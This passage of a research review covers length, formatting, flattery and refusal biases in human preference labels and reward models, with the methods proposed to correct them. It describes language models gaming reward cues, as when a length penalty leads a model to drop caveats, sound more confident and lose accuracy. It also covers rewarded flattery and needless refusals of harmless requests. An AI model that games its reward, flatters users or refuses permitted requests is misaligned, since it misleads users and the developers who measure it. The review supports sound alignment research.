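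Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects win rates mainly through information mass. They then propose AdapAlpaca, a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark that compares each response with a reference answer of similar length. This fits poorly with their conclusion, because if longer responses win by containing more useful information, matching their length removes a real advantage along with any bias. AdapAlpaca is useful to a developer who wants to know how well a model uses a given number of words, but that is a narrower construct than quality.

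### Reversing which response is longer

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks, such as drafting arguments against a summary judgment brief. The instructions asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. Practising lawyers then compared responses from different levels, and chose the one from the higher level in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons.

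The higher-level response was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, and excellent responses were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. An analyst could hardly separate length from quality in data like these. Looking at the size of the length difference didn't clearly help either, because the higher-level response won 64.0% of comparisons in the quarter with the smallest word-count gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest.

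Yang and colleagues therefore created the missing combination, a long response from a lower level. They kept each excellent response and had Claude write a new good or intermediate one that was longer by as many words as the original had been shorter. If the excellent response had 1,000 words and the intermediate one had 500, the new target was 1,500. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 comparisons, each matched with one they had made before:

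| Comparison | Number | Excellent response won originally | Excellent response won after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The drop of 26.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 41.1. To interpret the drop, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helped the excellent response as much as being shorter hurt it, and that the reversal changed nothing else. Under these assumptions, 13.3 points of the original 20.3-point lead over an even split are associated with length and 7.0 with everything else. Length accounts for about 66% of the lead, with an interval from about 44% to 94%.

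They say explicitly that this figure doesn't isolate length bias. A longer legal analysis may be better because it covers more exceptions and details. Writing a new response to a word target can also change its quality in other ways. The comparison model shows how much these possibilities matter. Let g be the excellent response's original lead in quality and δ the quality that the other response gained when Claude rewrote it at greater length. Treating all pairs alike, the two win rates give

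- ln(0.703/0.297) = 0.86 = g + β
- ln(0.437/0.563) = −0.25 = g − δ − β

There are three unknowns and only two equations, so the estimate of β depends on what the analyst assumes about δ:

| Quality gained by the longer rewrite, δ | Excellent response's original lead, g | Length coefficient, β | Longer of two equally good responses wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 (padding made it worse) | 0.15 | 0.71 | 67% |
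| 0 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 64% |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 58% |
| 1.12 | 0.86 | 0 | 50% |

Completeness was one of the six dimensions, and the new intermediate responses were about three times as long as the old ones, so δ could well be positive. But length bias could be zero only if the rewritten responses were better than the excellent ones, even though Claude still had instructions to write worse ones. That seems unlikely, so the lawyers probably had some bias towards length, but its size is very uncertain.

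An independent measure of quality could narrow the range. In JudgmentBench, lawyers scored the responses using detailed rubrics written by legal experts. The higher-level response scored higher in only 54.2% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Yang and colleagues can't tell whether the levels differed less in quality than their names suggest, which would leave more of the lawyers' preference to be explained by length, or the rubrics left out qualities that experienced lawyers recognize. Other lawyers could help by reading the longer rewrites and marking which of the added passages a client could use.

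### Changing one cue alone

The lawyers' experiment follows a causal approach to bias, in which a cue is spurious if changing it alone should not change the preference. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe preference data in terms of a medical trial, where the prompt and the two responses are the treatment and the label is the outcome. Each pair of responses that an annotator could have seen has a potential outcome, which is the label the annotator would have given. The effect of a cue is the difference between the potential outcomes with and without it, but the dataset normally contains only one of these outcomes.

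An experiment can show whether changing the cue does change people's choices. Whether it should is a question about the construct. The two questions lead to different verdicts:

| Changing the cue alone changes people's choices | The instructions count the cue as quality | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | The cue predicts labels only because it accompanies something else |
| Yes | No | The cue is spurious, and the labels are biased |
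| Yes | Yes | The cue is part of quality |

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mainly use "spurious" for the first row, where a reward model relies on a feature that never influenced anybody's choice. Correcting the model's training could fix this without changing the labels. But if annotators do choose responses for their length, length is a true cause of the labels, and that correction would leave the bias in place.

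As with counterfactual pairs, it is hard to change one cue alone, because many features of text occur together. For example, few responses are both complete and very short. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much such correlations matter. They used responses with scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, and generated labels from a known formula that gave a quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three quarters to instructions. They then trained reward models on data in which the two scores had different correlations:

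| Correlation in training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar data hardly changed, so a developer who tested only on such data would not notice the problem. The two scores had a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset, close to the value in the third row. More data would eventually solve the problem, but only if some responses broke the pattern.

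Different kinds of responses can also come from systematically different groups of annotators. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of doctors who ask a chatbot specialized questions, receive answers full of medical terms and prefer those answers. Jargon then predicts a win partly because of who is asking. Removing the jargon might make the answer worse for a doctor and better for a patient, so classifying jargon as simply spurious or simply part of quality would be wrong for one of them.

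The right amount of a cue can also depend on the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, and that either can be too short or too long. A single β can't represent a preference that peaks at an intermediate amount. If most responses in a dataset are shorter than the best length, β will be positive even though annotators only want an adequate answer.

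### Flattery, formatting and refusals

Praise can be useful feedback if it is true, so it is not always a spurious cue. Suppose a user asks for comments on an essay, and two responses give the same advice, but one also says that the argument is well organized. An experimenter could add that sentence to responses about both well-organized and badly organized essays. If it raised the chance of winning equally for both, annotators would be rewarding praise whether or not it was deserved, and the cue would be spurious. If it helped only with the well-organized essays, they would be rewarding accuracy.

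Warmth without any factual claim is harder to classify. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Under the second meaning, a kind tone is part of what the label should record. The developer has to choose a meaning and write it into the annotators' instructions. That meaning might differ between a grieving user and one debugging a program.

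In the counterfactual pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more structured version of the same content about 90% of the time. An experimenter could test whether this preference reflects quality by giving readers either version and measuring how quickly and accurately they find an answer or follow a procedure. If lists help readers with recipes and installation instructions, a preference for lists on those prompts reflects quality, but the same preference would be suspect for a letter of condolence. On the French comparison site, code blocks helped chatbots on coding tasks and hurt them on writing tasks, which suggests that users respond at least partly to usefulness.

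Whether a flagged cue is spurious can depend on the prompt, and refusals are the clearest example. Refusing may be correct when a user asks how to make a weapon, but it is a failure when the user asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife. The analyst should at least estimate separate refusal coefficients for harmful and harmless requests, and someone other than the annotators should decide which requests are harmful.

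Even then, the data may not contain the necessary comparisons. In the Anthropic dataset that Revel and colleagues analysed, some annotators wrote ordinary requests and judged responses by helpfulness, while others wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour and judged by harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version in which earlier researchers had added artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as helpfulness judgements on provocative prompts. When the training data included none of these combinations, all three of their reward models predicted just under 55% of the labels for them correctly, barely better than chance. Accuracy improved as more were included. An analyst with only the original labels would have little basis for saying how people who cared about helpfulness would judge a refusal of a harmful request.

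### Labels without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels may not record a view of quality that a cue could distort, although every judgment so far assumes that the annotator had one. They distinguish non-attitudes, where the annotator has no preference and answers only because the task requires it, from preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever they notice. Other labels reflect measurement faults, such as a misread question, and some record genuine preferences.

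The evidence comes from people who rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, one annotator scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on another. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Across three such pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

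Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had scored identical material at least 15 points apart. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes and 32% to be constructed preferences. All 44 cases were already known to be inconsistent, so these percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all labels. The studies also used ratings on a 100-point scale, and people may be more consistent when they choose between two responses side by side, especially if one is clearly better.

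However, the inconsistency affected the results. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

One reply is that the Bradley–Terry model already allows for unstable choices. Someone who picks response A in 75% of contexts has a weak but usable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the choices vary because different legitimate considerations come to mind. They reject it when the choices follow the wording or the order of presentation, or when there is no preference at all. The model fits the same kind of number in all of these cases.

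For some comparisons, such as between two greetings, a DIF analysis may have no construct to match on. Experts can rate the greetings, but their ratings won't correspond to anything the annotator was trying to judge. If annotators tend to choose the longer greeting, it is odd to say that length distorted their judgement of quality. These labels can still do damage, because a reward model may apply the same preference for length to medical or legal answers, where quality does differ.

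Repeated labels can help separate these cases. A developer could show some annotators the same pairs again after a few weeks, with the responses in the opposite order, and estimate β separately for pairs whose labels changed and pairs whose labels did not. If the cue effect appeared only in the pairs whose labels changed, that would suggest that annotators fall back on the cue when they have no firm view, and the developer could allow ties or discard those pairs. Repetition would not reveal differences between annotators who each interpret "helpful" consistently but in their own way. For that, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend DIF analysis across groups of annotators, interviews about how people understand the criteria, and clearer instructions.

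## What happens when a flagged cue is removed or controlled

Test developers drop or rewrite exam questions they decide are biased, but the owner of a preference dataset can rarely drop every pair that a cue might have affected. For example, *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) uses MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people labelled 10,461 comparisons. The two responses differ in length in 99.5% of those comparisons, so the owner has to correct for length and keep most of the data.

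### Four kinds of correction

| Correction | What the owner does | What it needs from the detection step |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping | Deletes a share 1 − e^(−β) of the pairs that the response with the cue won | β, with quality held fixed |
| Reweighting | Multiplies the weight of those pairs by e^(−β) | The same |
| Cue term | Includes β(c_i − c_j) during training and leaves it out when scoring new responses | β, or an assumption that determines it |
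| Added pairs | Adds pairs in which the cue doesn't predict the label | A way to change the cue without changing quality |

In the invented set of 1,000 preference pairs, the longer response wins 630 times and loses 370 times, and β is 0.44. The owner might delete 260 of the 630 wins at random, so that long and short responses win equally often. This overcorrects, because the longer response is better in 600 of the pairs and should win more often. The deletion lowers the longer response's log-odds by 0.53 at every level of quality, which leaves a β of −0.09. Deleting 226 wins at random would have removed the bias and kept the effect of quality. Multiplying the weight of all 630 wins by 0.64 does the same without discarding any labels.

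Singhal and colleagues tried balancing their data by length. Few of the changes they tested reduced the correlation between reward and length while keeping the reward model accurate. On the machine-written data, the length bias remained after balancing. Balancing worked better on data from technical question-and-answer sites, perhaps because the reward model could learn other features there.

A cue term also works by changing the weights of the pairs. Ferrara and colleagues added a cue term to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. At the start of ordinary DPO, every pair has a weight of 0.5. With the cue term and a β of 0.44, a pair starts with a weight of 0.39 if the longer response won and 0.61 if the shorter one won. The ratio of these weights is again 0.64. The weights then change as the model learns.

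The training program can estimate β as it runs, although Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels alone don't determine β here either. Their method reaches a definite answer because it starts from the original language model with β at zero and adjusts β faster than it adjusts the model.

On MultiPref, a response counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other one. Treating every excess win by long responses as bias gives a β of 0.99. In the training runs, β settled at 0.77–0.81 for a small language model and 0.69–0.71 for a larger one. Ordinary DPO had made the small model's responses 96 tokens longer, and the cue term removed about half of that increase. We can't tell whether half was the right amount without an outside measure of quality.

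### Correcting by too much

If the owner corrects for b when the true coefficient is β, the reward model learns q + (β − b)c. Suppose β is 0.2 per hundred words, but the analysis estimates b as 0.5 because the experts' ratings missed some of the useful content in long responses. A response that is 300 words longer than its rival and better by 0.8 in log-odds should win 69% of the time. After the correction, it has a net disadvantage of 0.1 and wins only about 48%.

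Fixed penalties are especially likely to cause this error because they aren't estimated from the data. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) found that a fixed length penalty made reward models prefer shorter responses. Its own method estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts that trend, which brought the correlation between reward and length close to zero. But this treats length as neutral, so it also removes reward for any quality that rises with length.

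R-DPO, a DPO method, uses a fixed cue coefficient with a published value of 0.02 per token. This value implies that annotators would choose the longer of two equally good responses 88% of the time if it had 100 extra tokens. Ferrara and colleagues found that this value cut the model's responses to 138 tokens, so they used 0.005 in their main comparison. The resulting models predicted annotators' choices about 4 percentage points less accurately when the responses differed clearly in length than when they didn't. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that R-DPO had reversed the length bias. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that ignored length would also have trouble predicting labels that favour length.

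Length corrections can also lower accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer response. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small model to predict reward from length alone. The curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened. They then trained the reward model to fit the labels while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that curve. On held-out pairs from Anthropic's data, accuracy changed as follows:

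| Pairs | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after | Gemma2-9B, before | Gemma2-9B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1% | 69.8% | 66.4% | 67.3% |
| People chose the longer response | 80.7% | 73.6% | 80.9% | 69.1% |
| People chose the shorter response | 56.9% | 65.7% | 47.6% | 66.4% |

Zhao and colleagues argue that the losses in the second row show that the reward model stopped relying on a shortcut. A model that always picked the longer response would get every pair in that row right and every pair in the third row wrong. But the longer response may really have been better in some of the pairs that the reward model newly gets wrong. The best evidence for their view comes from language models they trained with DPO on labels from the Qwen reward models. The correction shortened responses from 1,089 to 757 characters on average, yet raised their win rate from 61.7% to 67.3% before any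 adjustment for length.

A correction that works on average can still fail on prompts that call for long answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often value thorough explanations and sometimes ask for them. A correction that depends only on length subtracts the same amount from a detailed answer to such a request as from an equally long, rambling answer to a simple question. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested on mathematics problems show the possible harm, since they chose incorrect solutions more often when the correct one was verbose.

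Lamparth and colleagues retested the calibration method on five reward models by having each one pick the best of several responses. Across all responses, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model chooses between responses to the same prompt, and the correction worked much less well there. On AlpacaEval, the four newer models all favoured shorter responses after calibration, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On mathematics problems, all five favoured longer responses, and one lost 3.6 points of accuracy. Analysts should therefore compare responses within each prompt, both to estimate a cue's effect and to check the correction.

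### Training on ties

Adding pairs doesn't require a numerical estimate of β. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in a cue, with a winner chosen at random. A model that relies on the cue will predict these labels confidently and be wrong half the time, so training reduces its reliance on the cue. The ties have little effect on what the model learns about quality, because the two responses don't differ in quality.

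The labels must be random because if the response with the cue always lost, the model would learn to penalize the cue instead of ignoring it. The retraining by Bharadwaj and colleagues carries this risk because they added the cue only to rejected responses.

Moya and colleagues identify two ways in which a model comes to rely on a spurious cue. Preferred responses may contain more of it on average, or it may tend to accompany real quality, so that the model gives it some of the credit. More data of the same kind fixes neither problem. In a simplified model with small differences in scores, adding ties reduces the weight on the cue to at most this fraction of its original value:

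αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)s).

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ is the average squared difference in the cue in ordinary pairs, and s is the same average in ties. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and s equals λ, up to 75% of the weight remains. If s is five times λ, no more than 37.5% remains. Ties with large differences in the cue are therefore much more useful, but a moderate number of them won't remove the bias completely.

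To test the method on a language model, Moya and colleagues invented a set of hotel choices. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size and building age merely went along with quality in the training data:

| Test data | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlations as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Correlations suppressed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
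| Correlations reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

The gains are large, but the experiment had an exact formula for quality, so finding ties was easy. Moya and colleagues say that constructing ties systematically at scale remains an open problem. They also assume that the cue never influenced people's choices. If annotators do favour length, the ordinary labels will keep training the model to prefer longer responses, which counteracts the ties. If the longer response in a supposed tie is better, the random label overcorrects by training the model to treat the extra content as worthless.

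### When another cue takes over

Reducing the reward for one cue can increase a language model's use of another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to longer responses and to more confident ones. Without a length correction, a language model can score higher by writing longer responses, which often contain caveats. Once the developer penalizes length, the language model can score higher by dropping the caveats, because this makes the response shorter and more confident, and confidence is still rewarded.

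The outcome depends on how the cues and quality are correlated in the starting language model's responses. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, the reward adds up length, a second cue and true quality, and the correction removes length. In suitable units, the correction then changes the average of each other feature by minus its correlation with length:

| Correlation of length with the second cue | Correlation of length with quality | Change in the second cue | Change in quality | Result |
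|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better quality, with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the benchmark are the same in all four cases, so every benchmark score is the same too, even if the developer knows the exact quality of every benchmark response. To distinguish the cases, the developer has to look at responses that a language model produces under the corrected reward.

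In their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model with three billion parameters by reinforcement learning. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per hundred tokens and repeated the training four times at each setting. As the penalty increased, the averages changed as follows:

| Measure | No penalty | With the length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
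| Confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes. It is less clear that the shift to confidence caused the loss of accuracy, because the rise in confidence was small and some of the loss may be overcorrection, if shorter answers left out useful reasoning.

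Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar shift with R-DPO at its published strength. Responses became much shorter, but the share with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. Flattery may also replace length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a length penalty could reward them.

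### Correcting cues together and testing again

A test with planted biases shows the advantage of correcting cues together. Ferrara and colleagues signed responses with first names and simulated annotators who, on average, favoured names typical of women and names typical of Black Americans. Ordinary DPO raised the language model's probability of signing with a woman's name from 0.50 to 0.96. Cue terms for both gender and race removed 89% of this shift and 81% of the shift towards names typical of Black Americans. A cue term for gender alone removed only 28% of the first shift and 1% of the second. The model had concentrated on names typical of Black women, so the uncorrected racial bias also kept the share of women's names high.

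The owner doesn't always need a separate coefficient for each cue. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, train a reward model with two additions to the usual procedure. One demands a larger gap in reward when two responses have similar cues, which pushes the model to find some other difference between them. The other penalizes the squared correlation between reward and each cue:

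loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σ corr(r, c_k)².

K measures how similar the two responses' cues are, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the additions. The resulting reward model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. The model scored 87.8% on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 87.0% for the best alternative tested. On RM-Bench, it scored 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the best alternative. But on RM-Bench's hardest questions, it scored 46.9%, while another model scored 53.0%.

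Zero correlation with the reward is also a questionable target for cues that accompany quality. For example, Ye and colleagues include AI ratings of helpfulness among their features, and penalizing the reward's correlation with those ratings could remove part of what it should measure.

Because cues overlap and corrections have side effects, the analyst should estimate them jointly and repeat the analysis after each correction, much as purification retests exam questions:

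1. Estimate the coefficients of all suspected cues in one model, with quality held fixed.
2. Correct for the cues judged spurious, all at the same time.
3. Use the corrected reward to train a language model briefly or to choose the best of several responses, then measure all the cues and the correctness of the results.
4. Collect labels for some of these new responses, estimate the coefficients again, and repeat until the remaining effects are too small to matter.

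Purification reanalyses the same answers each time, but a corrected reward leads to different responses, so the old pairs can't show whether the correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two different starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and flattery. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported information to rule out substitution. Their own procedure can rule it out only for the cues the developer measures.
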